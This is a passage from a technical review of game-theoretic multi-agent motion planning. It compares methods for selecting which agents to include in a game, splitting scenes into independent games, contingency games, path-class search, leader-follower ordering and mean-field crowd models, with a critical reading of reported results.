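With nine agents, Chahine and colleagues could also solve the full game for comparison. Under most rules, considering three or more others kept the agents about as far apart as the full game did. Considering three others makes a four-player game, which takes roughly an eleventh of the work of a nine-player game if the work grows with the cube of the number of players. The Jacobian and Hessian rules did worse than the nearest-neighbour rule. Chahine and colleagues suggest that this is because these rules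 measure only the short-term effect of a change in controls and ignore where the agents are heading.

With 25 agents, the barrier functions did best, and the nearest-neighbour rule did poorly even when each agent considered four others. The collision penalty begins when two agents are closer than a certain radius. When each agent considered only one other, the smallest distance between any two agents fell below 40% of that radius with the cost-evolution rule, but stayed above 60% with the control barrier function. The control barrier function also did best with 27 quadrotors, as long as each considered at least two others.

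In one sample run, the nearest-neighbour rule twice selected an agent on a collision course so late that the ego agent had to swerve. The control barrier function had already selected the relevant agents and left out a closer one that was hardly moving.

These are good reasons to take velocity into account, but Chahine and colleagues tuned κ for these simulations, while the nearest-neighbour rule has nothing to tune. They also measured distances but not computing times.

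Another problem with local games is that agents may select different players. If agent 1 includes agent 2 but agent 2 leaves out agent 1, then agent 1 expects agent 2 to make room, and agent 2 plans as though agent 1 weren't there. This can happen even when all agents run the same software.

### Keeping the others as moving obstacles

A planner can leave agents out of the negotiation and still account for them. In *Selective Negotiations for Scaling Stochastic Dynamic Games*, Vakil and Pierson treat these agents as *asocial*, meaning they follow fixed controls over the planning horizon. The ego agent steers around them but doesn't expect them to react. In effect, it uses predict-then-plan for the asocial agents and a game for the rest. The asocial category also covers obstacles that have no objective, such as a gate that opens and closes.

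Making an agent asocial is safer than deleting it but saves much less computation. Vakil and Pierson study games where agents are uncertain about one another's positions, so the planner also has to track a covariance matrix with about (Nn)²/2 distinct entries. The value functions then have about (Nn)² rows and columns, and multiplying matrices of that size takes about (Nn)⁶ operations, or N⁷n⁶ for all N agents. Making an agent asocial removes its value function but leaves its state in the remaining value functions, so the work falls only to N_social × N⁶n⁶. With three social agents out of ten, this reduces the work by a factor of 3.3, whereas deleting the other seven would reduce it by a factor of about 4,600.

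Over 50 trials of one game, selective negotiation cut computation time by 38%, mostly because the solver needed 28% fewer iterations on average. In a second test, an ego car had to get past three others in narrow traffic. Treating one of them as asocial made each iteration 10% faster, and treating two as asocial made it 21% faster. The formula predicts 25% and 50%, so other parts of the program must take much of the time with only four cars.

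Vakil and Pierson chose the social agents by distance in this test. With only one social agent allowed, the ego car was slow to start negotiating with a relevant oncoming car. It then strayed 8% further from its shortest path and accelerated and braked more. With two social agents, it strayed 11% less than with all three. Both differences are small compared with the variation between trials, so although selecting an agent late could plausibly make the ego car drive worse, the test doesn't establish by how much.

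### Learning whom to keep

Recognizing and tracking every road user also takes computing time, so engineers of self-driving cars faced a similar selection problem before anyone applied it to games. In *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation* (2019), Refaat, Ding and colleagues replayed recorded drives in simulation, logged which agents caused the planner's actions, and trained a model to rank agents by that influence. *Importance is in your attention* (2022) found that the weights a trajectory-prediction network places on each agent are a good indicator of its importance.

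The Player Selection Network of Qiu and colleagues learns a mask of zeros and ones that selects which agents to include in a game. Trying all 2ᴺ⁻¹ possible masks during training would mean solving 512 games for ten agents and 524,288 for twenty. Gradient-based training also can't optimize such a mask directly, because its values don't vary continuously.

Qiu and colleagues therefore let each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1 during training. This soft mask multiplies the ego agent's coupling costs, which become

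Σⱼ mᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

An agent with a weight of 0.5 counts half as much as usual. One training step then works as follows:

1. The network reads the last second of every agent's movement and outputs the weights.
2. A game solver computes the equilibrium with the weighted costs.
3. A loss function scores the ego agent's trajectory and the weights.
4. The program works out how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts the network.

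The fourth step requires a differentiable solver, which returns the slope of its solution as well as the solution itself. If y is the equilibrium and G(y, m) = 0 are its optimality conditions, then

dy/dm = −(∂G/∂y)⁻¹ ∂G/∂m

so the program doesn't have to solve the game again for each small change in the mask. For example, suppose a robot chooses a sidestep u to minimize u² + m(1 − u)², with u in metres and the other agent standing still. Its best choice is u = m/(1 + m). At m = 0.5, the robot moves 33 cm, and the slope is 0.44, so raising the weight by 0.1 would move it about 4 cm further.

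### The loss terms

Qiu and colleagues train one version of the network for planning and another for prediction:

L_plan = L_binary + σ₃ L_sparsity + σ₄ L_cost

L_pred = L_binary + σ₁ L_sparsity + σ₂ L_similarity

The σ's are fixed weights, and the terms are:

- L_binary = (1/N) Σⱼ mᵢⱼ(1 − mᵢⱼ), which is zero when every entry is 0 or 1 and largest when every entry is 0.5. It pushes the soft mask towards a real yes-or-no choice.
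- L_sparsity = (1/N) Σⱼ mᵢⱼ, which charges for each agent included. With ten agents, each full inclusion adds 0.1.
- L_cost, the ego agent's cost when it follows the trajectory from the weighted game while the others follow their trajectories from the full game.
- L_similarity, the distance between the computed and the observed positions of the ego agent, summed over time.

The planning network thus learns to include an agent only if doing so lowers the ego agent's cost by enough to justify a larger game. A weakness of L_cost is that the other agents in the full game have already made room for the ego agent, so the network may learn to ignore someone who always steps aside in the game, even though a real pedestrian looking at a phone may not.

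At run time, the planner keeps only the agents with weights above 0.5. The network needs only past movements, or only past positions in one version, and doesn't use the other agents' controls or cost functions. The game solver does require the selected agents' goals, so Qiu and colleagues add a Goal Inference Network, which estimates each agent's destination from the same second of movement. They train it on computed equilibria with known destinations. During planning, it estimates the other agents' goals only once, at the start.

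### Planning among ten agents

In the main planning test, ten simulated agents with known goals crossed a square seven metres wide, with a horizon of five seconds. The agents avoided each other because of a penalty, not a hard constraint. The player counts include the ego agent.

| Rule | Average players in the game | Average smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full game | 10 | 0.568 m |
| Player Selection Network, weight above 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.504 m |
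| Player Selection Network, top two | 3 | 0.516 m |
| Everyone within 1.5 m | 2.29 | 0.477 m |
| Two nearest | 3 | 0.480 m |
| Control barrier function, top two | 3 | 0.480 m |

The network kept just over a quarter of the players with a modest loss of safety, as the ego agent passed about 6 cm closer to others than in the full game. The network's advantage over the simple distance rule is less convincing. It is 2.7 cm, with standard errors as large as 4.2 cm, and the distance rule used fewer players. When both methods used three players, the network beat the nearest-neighbour rule by 3.5 cm, which is still within the margin of error. The network also did better in the four-agent test, so its small advantage may be real.

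In the four-agent test, the network kept an average of 1.32 players, or 0.32 agents besides the ego agent. The ego agent must therefore have planned alone in at least 68% of its replanning steps. Much of the saving comes from these steps, since they involve no game to solve.

### Twenty agents, real pedestrians and unknown goals

The network can't take input from more agents than it was trained on. To test it with 20 agents, Qiu and colleagues first picked ten candidates by distance and had the network choose among them, so the results partly depend on the distance rule. The task was to predict the ego agent's path. The network's average position error was 0.32 or 0.33 metres, depending on the version, compared with 0.32 metres for the distance rule. The network used 2.3 to 2.8 players on average, and the distance rule used 3.2.

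Qiu and colleagues also tested the network, without retraining it, on recordings of ten real pedestrians from the CITR dataset. All the selection rules had nearly the same average error, between 0.493 and 0.499 metres, even though some kept one or two other people and the network often kept none. They report that the network's predictions were also better than the full game's. This supports using small games, but if it hardly matters whom a rule selects, the recordings probably contain few interactions that affect the prediction, which makes them a weak test of selection.

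Having to infer agents' goals affected prediction error far more than the choice of rule did. With ten agents and known goals, the error was 0.25 metres for the network and 0.24 for the distance rule. With inferred goals, both errors rose to 0.48 metres. A designer with limited time would probably do better to improve the estimates of people's goals before replacing a distance rule with a learned one.

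### Player counts and planning time

Qiu and colleagues report player counts for these tests because computing times vary between devices. In the conference version, Qiu, Palafox, Ellis and Fridovich-Keil said the framework reduces runtime. In the 2026 journal version, Qiu and colleagues say more cautiously that it reduces game size. The prediction tests saved no time because the program still solved the full game to move the other agents.

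Leaving players out very likely saves a lot of planning time, given how measured solve times grow with the number of players. But estimating the saving from the average player count makes it look too large. If work grows with the cube of the player count, going from 10 players to a constant 2.75 would cut it 48-fold. But the count can vary. If one player takes one unit of work, a planner that has one player half the time and five the other half averages 63 units, whereas a constant three players would take 27.

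A threshold rule selects the most players when the crowd is tightest, so planning takes longest when a late plan is most dangerous. Keeping only the top few agents limits the size of the game but may leave out one that matters. A sensible compromise would be to cap the number of players a threshold can select and treat the remaining agents as moving obstacles.

### Influence through a third agent

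An agent can affect the ego agent without ever coming near it. Suppose a truck swerves towards a cyclist, who then moves towards the ego car. If each road user moves aside by half as much as its neighbour moves towards it, a one-metre swerve by the truck shifts the cyclist by 50 cm and the ego car by 25 cm. A planner that selects agents by distance may include the cyclist but leave out the truck, and it would then predict that the cyclist will ride straight on.

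Neuman and Tuschmann (2026), in *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs*, prove when such chains fade. In their model, a graph links the agents that affect each other directly, and each agent responds to the average action of its neighbours. Let ρ be an upper limit on how strongly an agent's best response changes with that average, and M the largest size of an action. If a planner solves a game that contains only the agents within k links of the ego agent, the error in the ego agent's action is at most

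2ρᵏM

provided that ρ is below 1. With ρ = 0.5, eight links guarantee an error below 1% of M. With ρ = 0.9, it takes 51. Including only direct neighbours gives a bound of M when ρ = 0.5, which is no useful guarantee, although the actual error may be much smaller.

The condition ρ < 1 is closely related to the one under which simultaneous best responses converged in the five-agent example. It also implies that the game has only one equilibrium. A merge has at least two equilibria, so the theorem doesn't cover the close encounters that are hardest to plan for. There, a distant truck that changes who goes first may change the ego car's whole plan.

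The theorem covers agents that commit to plans or respond to random events. *Some remarks on Linear-quadratic closed-loop games with many players* (2024) shows that distant players' influence can also become negligible under feedback strategies, in games where the couplings between players weaken with distance.

Ignoring distant agents can even improve a strategy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) computed feedback strategies that depend on fewer of the other agents. When agents had noisy observations of one another, these strategies had up to 77% lower cost than standard Nash strategies, probably because a strategy that responds to every agent also responds to the errors in every agent's measured position.

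### Splitting a scene into independent games

A planner can sometimes shrink the game without approximation. If two groups of cars can no longer get in each other's way, it can solve a separate game for each group, and the two equilibria together form an equilibrium of the full game. *Factorization of Dynamic Games over Spatio-Temporal Resources* (Zanardi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) applies this to games solved by listing joint states, where splitting helps most. For ten cars with three options each, splitting the scene into groups of 3, 3, 2 and 2 reduces 59,049 joint choices to 72. If solving time grew with the cube of the number of cars, the same split would reduce it by a factor of only about 14.

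Their first algorithm starts by solving each car's problem as though that car were alone, and records every patch of road the car could still occupy at each future time. Whenever it generates a new joint state, it links any two cars whose patches overlap in place and time. Each connected group of cars then becomes its own game. The groups can split again later but never merge.

The second algorithm splits off single cars earlier because, for a single car, it checks only the patches on the car's *best* route. A car about to clear an intersection could brake and block someone, but it has no reason to, so the algorithm can treat it separately.

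Zanardi and colleagues tested both on a multi-lane intersection, with three possible accelerations per car and two-second time steps. The times include the extra work of checking for splits.

| Cars | No splitting | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 s | 0.85 s | 0.82 s |
| 3 | 26.7 s | 11.5 s | 8.8 s |
| 4 | 1,568 s | 63.5 s | 54.2 s |
| 5 | out of memory | 989 s | 591 s |

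With four cars, the second algorithm is 29 times faster, and the number of game states falls from 465,567 to 10,041. Adding a fifth car still multiplies the solving time by 11. Zanardi and colleagues expect a faster programming language to cut the times by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Even then, five cars would take at least 0.6 seconds, too long for a planner that has 0.1 seconds.

Exact splitting also fails in the crowds where it would help most. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second can cover 7.5 metres in five seconds, so any two people within 15 metres of each other could meet in that time. In the seven-metre square that Qiu and colleagues used, every person is therefore linked to all the others, and the first algorithm would start with a single ten-player game.

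The links between agents can also be indirect. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) splits a driving game only where the branches of its interaction graph share no agent. In one of its examples, one car affects two branches, so both have to stay in the same game.

*Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (2026) splits the game even when the parts are not independent. It divides two opposing teams into small groups, solves each group's game separately and combines the values to estimate the outcome of the full game. For example, three red agents and two blue agents can be grouped in six ways. Each agent belongs to only one group, so the estimate leaves out any effect an agent has on those in other groups. However, the program chooses the groups again at every time step.

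## Unknown intentions and passing orders: contingency games and path classes

Even in a small game, the planner has to work out what the other agents intend to do and who will go first. If each of four other cars may keep its lane, merge or leave the road, the ego car faces 3⁴ = 81 joint scenarios, each with its own game. Any two agents that meet can also pass in two ways, such as on the left or the right, or by going first or second. N agents form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so there are up to 2^(N(N−1)/2) combinations of these choices.

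| Agents | Scenarios, three intentions per other agent | Passing combinations | Orders through one crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 27 | 64 | 24 |
| 5 | 81 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 6 | 243 | 32,768 | 720 |

Many passing combinations are impossible. If all the cars go through one narrow gap, car A can't go before B, B before C and C before A. The possible combinations are those that put the cars in a single order, and N cars have N! such orders. Cars whose paths never meet don't have to choose who goes first.

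Five agents have up to 81 × 1,024 = 82,944 combinations of scenario and way of passing. RD3G took 137 ms on average to solve a five-car merge, so at that rate solving that many games one after another would take more than three hours.

Planners have to handle unknown intentions and passing orders differently, though. The ego car can't choose what other drivers want, so its plan has to be safe in every plausible scenario. It needs only one good passing order, but the other drivers have to follow the same one.

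### When two cars expect different equilibria

When a car merges from a ramp, either it or the highway car can go first while the other yields, and both outcomes are equilibria. Le Cleac'h and colleagues started ALGAMES from 20 random sets of trajectories in such a merge, and it converged to these two outcomes.

If two cars each compute their own equilibrium, they may pick different ones. They are then on course to collide if both expect to go first, or they slow down for each other if both expect to yield.

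Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested this by giving two simulated cars, each running its own copy of ALGAMES, deliberately different starting guesses. In a third of 100 merges, the cars began with conflicting predictions. After repeated replanning, only 2 of the 100 merges still had a conflict. In one example, each car first planned to let the other go ahead, but 0.2 seconds later both expected the ramp car to go first. A conflict can end because one equilibrium becomes impossible, for instance when a car can no longer brake hard enough to yield. When a conflict persisted, each car kept to its own solution. For such cases, Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest that a car should estimate which equilibrium the other is following and switch to it.

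This is encouraging, but both cars used the same solver and replanned quickly. When Engle and colleagues had robots carry out plans from different equilibria without replanning, most of the tested cases ended in collisions. Disagreement also becomes more likely with more agents. If each pair independently disagreed a third of the time, six cars would all agree at the start in only 0.2% of cases.

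*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) addresses the choice for two vehicles that know each other's goals. It represents the area around them as a 3 × 3 grid, takes the Nash equilibria of the grid game as the permitted joint manoeuvres, and adds a rule for choosing among them. Two vehicles have 81 joint positions on the nine cells, while six would have 531,441, so listing all the equilibria is much more practical for two vehicles than for a busy junction.

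### One plan with several branches

*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* explains why it can be unsafe for a planner to estimate another agent's most likely intention and ignore the rest. When a car has just entered an intersection, its movement may fit both going straight and turning left, but a planner with a single estimate can still act as if the car will certainly go straight. The paper instead trains a neural network to produce a range of plausible objectives from observed movement and camera images, which may show a turn signal before the car starts to turn.

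The planner then needs a way to use those probabilities. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) considers a car approaching a pedestrian in the middle of the road who may keep walking or turn back. The pedestrian's choice is uncertain at first but will probably become clear within a second or two. A contingency game therefore gives the car one plan for both scenarios until a branching time t_b, and a separate plan for each scenario after that.

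Write b(s) for the probability of scenario s, and uˢ for the ego agent's controls in that scenario. The ego agent minimizes its expected cost

Σₛ b(s) J(uˢ, vˢ)

where vˢ stands for the other agents' controls in scenario s. Its own controls must satisfy

uˢ(t) = uʳ(t) for all scenarios s and r, and every step t before t_b

The collision constraints apply in every scenario. Each of the other agents has one plan per scenario, which is its best response to the ego agent's plan in that scenario. Together, the plans form a generalized Nash equilibrium.

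A simple example, which leaves out the pedestrian's reactions, shows the effect of the shared part. Suppose the car has two steps to move sideways. It must end up 1 metre to the left if the pedestrian keeps walking and 1 metre to the right if the pedestrian turns back, and it learns which after the first step. The car minimizes the expected sum of the squares of its two movements. If the pedestrian keeps walking with probability 80%, the best first movement is 30 cm to the left. The car then moves another 70 cm left or 1.3 metres right.

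If the car commits to the likelier case, it moves 0.5 metres left in the first step and has to move 1.5 metres right if it was wrong. If it can move at most 1.4 metres per step, a wrong guess leaves it without a safe plan. A planner that assumes it will never learn which case is true has to stop the car, because no single sequence of movements ends both on the left and on the right.

These two alternatives correspond to the extreme branching times. With t_b = 1, the scenarios share no controls, so the car has to pick one scenario's plan, while with t_b = T they share the whole plan. Peters and colleagues estimate a time in between by treating the predicted movements in each scenario as observations and calculating when the car would become nearly certain which scenario is true. They use the latest of these times, and always keep at least the first control shared so that the car has a single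 control to carry out.

They compared the planners in simulations of the pedestrian crossing and a highway overtaking manoeuvre, with 70 starting positions for each. Planners that relied on the most probable intention or on constant-velocity forecasts failed significantly more often than the others, each of which failed in under 1% of runs. Contingency planning also had a lower cost than planning as though the uncertainty would last for the whole horizon. A version that knew the true branching time did better still, so a better estimate of that time would help.

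The simulated people followed the same game model as the planner, and each had one of the two intentions on the planner's list. A real pedestrian might do something not on the list, such as stopping to pick something up. The planner also keeps the branching time fixed while it solves the game, so it doesn't plan to edge forward just to find out whether the pedestrian will wait.

### Solving the scenarios separately

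A contingency game gets large quickly because it contains a copy of the trajectory game for every scenario. With five standard cars planning 20 steps ahead, each copy has 600 state and control variables, so 81 scenarios have 48,600. Peters and colleagues report that their solver's work generally grows with the cube of the total size, so 81 scenarios would take about 531,000 times as much work as one.

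Solving the 81 games separately would take only 81 times the work of one, and they could run in parallel. But the solutions would generally start with different controls, and the ego car can carry out only one of them. Splitting methods solve the scenarios separately and then make them agree. Lechardoy and colleagues, in September 2026, used the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which repeats three steps:

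1. **Solve every scenario in parallel.** The ego agent's cost includes an extra charge for departing from the current proposal for the shared controls.
2. **Average the results.** The new proposal is an average of the controls from the scenarios that must still agree, adjusted by their current prices.
3. **Update the prices.** For each scenario s, λₛ ← λₛ + ρ(uˢ − c), where c is the shared proposal and ρ sets how strongly the method penalizes disagreement.

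In the pedestrian example, the separate solutions start by moving 50 cm left and 50 cm right. Weighting them by their probabilities gives 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30 cm left, so the first average is already correct. The multiplier updates then bring both solutions to that value. In a real game, the scenarios have different dynamics and the other agents react, so the average usually takes several rounds to converge.

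Lechardoy and colleagues also let agents reveal their intentions at different times. Suppose a robot meets two pedestrians, one behind the other, each with two possible intentions. The robot uses the same controls in all four scenarios until the first pedestrian's intention becomes clear. The scenarios then split into two pairs, and the robot uses the same controls within each pair until the second pedestrian's intention becomes clear. With a single branching time, the robot would have to either commit before the second pedestrian's intention is clear or keep hedging about the first after that intention is known.

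In 100 simulated crossings, the method with several branching times succeeded in 94% of runs, compared with 66% for a single branching time. The mean solve time fell from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds per planning step. Both versions ran eight rounds of ADMM, so the comparison doesn't measure how much time splitting saves over solving all the scenarios jointly. The scenario games may have been easier to solve with several branching times. Even the faster version took more than twice as long as the simulation's 0.2-second time step.

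Lechardoy and colleagues also demonstrated an overtaking manoeuvre with five agents and 16 scenarios. The ego car completed it safely, and the median solve time was 2.14 seconds per step on eight processor cores. Parallel hardware helps as long as there are enough cores, but each extra agent with two possible intentions doubles the number of scenarios.

The method doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. Standard convergence proofs for ADMM require convex problems, and trajectory games are generally not convex. The scenarios may also still be inconsistent with each other after a limited number of rounds. Some simulated failures happened because ADMM had not converged when the robot was close to violating a safety constraint.

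*Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* avoids listing joint scenarios by treating each agent's possible intentions as separate players, so five agents with three intentions each make 15 players. This works because an expected cost made up of pairwise terms depends only on the probabilities for each pair of intentions. The resulting game has a potential function, but according to the paper, solving it centrally can still take too long even for a small group, so the method divides the work with a form of ADMM. The method gives up branching plans, so each player has a single plan that doesn't depend on what it later learns about the others.

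### Factor graphs and a misleading N

Planners can also save time by making each contingency game easier to solve. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) does this with a factor graph, which links each term of the cost function only to the variables it contains. A term for one car's acceleration at one time step, for example, has no link to another car's steering three seconds later. The solver uses these links to skip calculations that would only produce zeros. It also replaces constraints with penalties, which removes the Lagrange multipliers and leaves fewer unknowns.

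For a three-car merge, the solver took 3 ms on average with 10 time steps and 39 ms with 30. Two competing solvers took about 0.4 and 1 second with 30 steps. In Schweppe and Schmuck's timing table, the columns labeled N = 10 to N = 30 give the number of time steps (T here), not the number of agents. The merge always has three cars, and the other benchmark has one car and one pedestrian, so the table doesn't show how solve time grows with the number of agents.

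The penalties reduce accuracy, so the computed trajectories were close to the reference solutions but not identical. The solver also combines the game into one optimization problem, and minimizing a single objective gives a Nash equilibrium only if the objective reflects every agent's incentives, as a potential function does.

Schweppe and Schmuck also limit the number of scenarios with a separate layer of their planner, which uses the current situation to decide which intentions matter and merges any that would lead to the same behaviour. On a TurtleBot 4 robot, the whole planner ran 20 times a second. The robot had to stay out of one area while another robot was there. When it planned with the contingency game, it anticipated that the other robot would enter and went elsewhere first, but without the game it drove straight in and broke the rule.

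### Searching over path classes

Passing combinations cause a different problem, because a solver that starts from one guess may never try the other combinations. Engle and colleagues give the example of a robot that could overtake another through a narrow space. A local solver that starts with the robot behind finds an equilibrium in which the robot stays behind, even though overtaking is also an equilibrium.

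A path that passes a pedestrian on the left and one that passes on the right belong to different homotopy classes. Two paths with the same end points are in the same class if one can be bent into the other without crossing an obstacle. Shifting the left-hand path slightly further left keeps it in the same class.

*Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation*, from April 2026, describes a planner that lists these classes before it solves any game:

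1. For each agent, it treats the others as stationary obstacles, places points to the left and right of each one, and connects the points into paths to the goal. It keeps the shortest path in each class.
2. It combines one path per agent in every possible way and scores each combination by path length, smoothness and how close the agents come. It keeps the K best combinations.
3. For each of these, it solves a potential game in which every agent must stay on the chosen side of the others. It then picks the solution with the lowest cost.

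If each of N agents has M paths, there are M^N combinations. One five-agent scene had 270. The quick scores in the second step don't always identify the best combination, so K has to be large enough to include it. In 100 simulations for each number of agents, the best combination was always among the top 3 for three agents, the top 8 for four and the top 22 for five. Over this range, K therefore has to grow almost threefold with each added agent.

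The mean times per planning step, in milliseconds, were:

| Stage | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the paths | 16 | 20 | 30 | 337 |
| Score the combinations | 0.35 | 1.5 | 21 | 624 |
| Solve the games | 6 | 23 | 117 | 183 |
| **Total** | **22** | **44** | **168** | **1,144** |

The game solver takes most of the time with five agents, but with six it takes only 183 ms of the 1,144 ms total, and the rest goes into finding and scoring paths. A faster game solver would hardly help with six agents. The six-agent total has a standard deviation of 2,046 ms, so some scenes must have taken several seconds. These times were measured with a fast version of the solver. Solving each game more fully raises the totals to 44 ms for three agents and 1,269 ms for six.

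In 100 simulated scenes, three robots reached their goals 9% sooner with the search than with a potential game that started from straight-line paths, and the mean smallest distance between them rose from 2.06 to 2.53 metres. In a test with two real robots and a person who walked unpredictably, the planner found another way around, while the solver without path classes crashed. One computer planned for both robots, so their plans couldn't conflict over which side to pass on.

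### Choosing who plans first

A leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, sets the order explicitly. The first agent commits to a plan, the second responds to it, and so on. If two cars agree on the order, they can't both expect to go first.

For a given order, planning can take very little computation. In sequential trajectory planning, the first agent plans as though it were alone, and each later agent avoids only those before it. This takes N single-agent solves and no repeated rounds. Hu, Dragotto and colleagues (2024) prove in *Who Plays First?* that the result is a local Stackelberg equilibrium if agents interact only through symmetric collision costs and the followers can still avoid a collision when the leader changes its plan slightly. The leader then gains nothing by changing its plan, because it has already minimized its private cost and the followers avoid collisions.

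That is also the main objection to such games in traffic. Le Cleac'h and colleagues point out that an open-loop leader whose cost depends only on its own trajectory can ignore collisions, which makes it too aggressive or its followers too passive. The order therefore matters a great deal, and N agents have N! possible orders, which is 720 for six agents and 40,320 for eight.

Hu and colleagues' method, Branch and Play, searches for the order with the lowest total cost. It builds a tree in which each branch fixes the first few places in the order. The agents without a place yet ignore one another, so the cost of the plans is an optimistic estimate for every order that starts this way. If this estimate is higher than the cost of a complete order already found, the search discards the branch.

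The search also saves time by checking for collisions. If two agents not yet placed in the order wouldn't collide, their relative order makes no difference. If none of the unplaced agents would collide, the current plans work for every remaining order. With eight aircraft and the first two places fixed, one calculation can then cover all 720 orders of the other six. In tests, this check halved the average computing time compared with discarding branches by cost alone. In the worst case, the search still has to try nearly every order, and the number of orders grows factorially with the number of agents.

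Hu and colleagues simulated aircraft on collision courses, with 100 trials for each number of aircraft. The mean time in seconds until the last one arrived was:

| Aircraft | Branch and Play | First come, first served | Random order | Nash solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.4 | 25.8 | 25.0 | 44.5 |
| 5 | 20.5 | 29.3 | 28.8 | 48.3 |
| 6 | 22.2 | 31.8 | 33.6 | 50.9 |

With six aircraft, the Nash solver exceeded the 55-second limit in 96% of trials, compared with 2% for Branch and Play. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a regulator who sets an order. They tested only the iterative linear-quadratic solver, so other Nash solvers might do better. First come, first served is a fairer comparison because it uses the same trajectory planner as Branch and Play. The gap between those two methods grew from about 5 seconds with four aircraft to nearly 10 with six.

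Branch and Play guarantees the best order only if its cost estimates are exact, which requires a globally optimal planner for each agent. Hu and colleagues use a fast local planner instead, so the search may discard a good order. In a simulated drone formation, they avoided repeating the full search for every small movement by updating the order twice a second and the trajectories ten times a second. Six drones took 67 seconds on average to form a half circle around a leader, compared with 89 seconds with a random order.

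The method suits air traffic control and delivery fleets, where a regulator can announce the order to everyone. A self-driving car can compute an order for the cars around it, but it can't make human drivers follow it.

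## Replacing individuals with a population: mean-field games for large crowds

The planners described so far track every agent separately, which is impractical for a thousand people leaving a stadium. A mean-field game replaces the individuals with a density, the number of agents per square metre at each place and time. Each agent responds to that density rather than to any particular neighbour.

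Two groups developed the idea independently in the mid-2000s. In *Mean field games*, Lasry and Lions (2007) named it after physics models in which each particle responds to the average effect of all the others. In *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) called their version the Nash certainty equivalence principle. The basic method assumes that agents are numerous, interchangeable and individually negligible. In a crowd of 1,000, one person makes up 0.1% of the density, so a planner can treat the density as fixed while it computes that person's best route.

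### One equation backward, one forward

Let m(t, x) be the density at place x and time t, and V(t, x) the cost that an agent at x still has to pay. Suppose an agent pays ½‖u‖² per second for moving at velocity u, plus F(x, m) for being at x in a crowd with density m. It also drifts at random, with strength ν. Cardaliaguet (2021), in *A short course on Mean field games*, analyses this case, in which the two equations are

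−∂V/∂t = νΔV − ½‖∇V‖² + F(x, m)

∂m/∂t = νΔm + ∇·(m∇V)

The first equation is a Hamilton-Jacobi equation like the ones for joint states, but covers only one representative agent. The agent's best velocity is −∇V, which points in the direction in which its remaining cost V falls fastest. The second equation describes how the crowd moves with that velocity while random motion spreads it out.

A solver can't simply step through both equations together, because it knows V only at the end of the horizon and m only at the start. It uses a loop instead:

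1. Guess the density at every place and time.
2. Solve the first equation backward to find the best response to that density.
3. Solve the second equation forward to find where the crowd goes if everyone responds this way.
4. Mix the new density with the earlier guesses and repeat until it stops changing.

At that point, the crowd that agents respond to is also the crowd they produce. This is a Nash equilibrium for an infinite population.

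The loop is a form of best response, and it can overshoot in the same way. Huang and colleagues prove that there is exactly one solution if any change in the predicted crowd causes a smaller change in the crowd that results. Repeating the loop then converges to it. Cardaliaguet gives a different condition for uniqueness, which applies to agents that dislike crowding. For any two densities m₁ and m₂,

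∫ [F(x, m₁) − F(x, m₂)] × [m₁(x) − m₂(x)] dx ≥ 0

and the cost at the end of the horizon must satisfy the same condition.

If agents prefer company, a game can have several equilibria, each with the crowd gathered in a different place. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, tested a game with at least three. Their solver reached one of these equilibria in 65–75% of runs when it started very close to it, but in only 25–45% when it started from the widest range of starting points they tried. A mean-field planner therefore still has to choose among equilibria, as a planner for two merging cars does.

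### What the computing time depends on

N doesn't affect the number of unknowns in either equation. The amount of computation depends on the number of grid cells, the number of time steps and the number of times the loop repeats. For drones in a 43 by 19 metre arena, a 20 cm grid has about 21,000 cells, whether there are 25 drones or 100. Halving the grid spacing gives four times as many cells. A simple explicit solver also needs about four times as many time steps to remain stable, so the total work increases about 16 times.

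The size of one agent's state matters far more. At 50 points per dimension, a position on a plane takes only 2,500 cells, but a 12-state quadrotor takes as many as the joint grid for three cars, which is too large to compute. Mean-field planners therefore usually represent each agent by its position alone. Even a third dimension can be a reason to change methods. *Occupation-Measure Mean-Field Control* (2026), which plans for cooperative drone swarms, checks its optimization method against a solution of the equations in two dimensions but relies on the optimization method alone in three.

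Guo and Laurière timed both approaches on a small road network where drivers choose routes and traffic on two of the roads slows as they fill up. They ran 20 updates each of a mean-field solver and counterfactual regret minimization, which extends regret matching to games with several moves. The mean-field solver's time stayed roughly constant from 2 to 50 drivers. With 50 drivers, it took 0.076 seconds, while counterfactual regret minimization took about 120 seconds.

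That is a factor of about 1,600, but the two solvers may not have reached the same accuracy in 20 updates. A method that models each agent separately can also be fast if the agents affect one another only through averages. In *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking Algorithm in Aggregative Games for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), 6 robots took 0.0029 seconds to reach an equilibrium and 200 took 0.52 seconds, so 33 times as many robots took 180 times as long.

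### The error in a finite crowd

Real crowds are finite, so the computed strategy is only an approximate equilibrium. Huang and colleagues prove that if everyone follows it, one agent can lower its cost by at most an amount of order

1/√N + ε

where ε is the largest gap between the assumed and actual share of any class of agents, such as pedestrians or cyclists. The square root comes from averaging, because the average of N independent positions typically misses its expected value by an amount proportional to 1/√N. The deviating agent also shifts the others, but only by about 1/N.

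The proof requires the agents' starting states and random disturbances to be independent, and agents may affect one another only through a population average. Costs and dynamics must be bounded and change smoothly with the agents' states. The basic theorem also considers only deviations that depend on the deviating agent's own state. Huang and colleagues extend it to agents that can see everyone, but only for certain forms of cost and dynamics.

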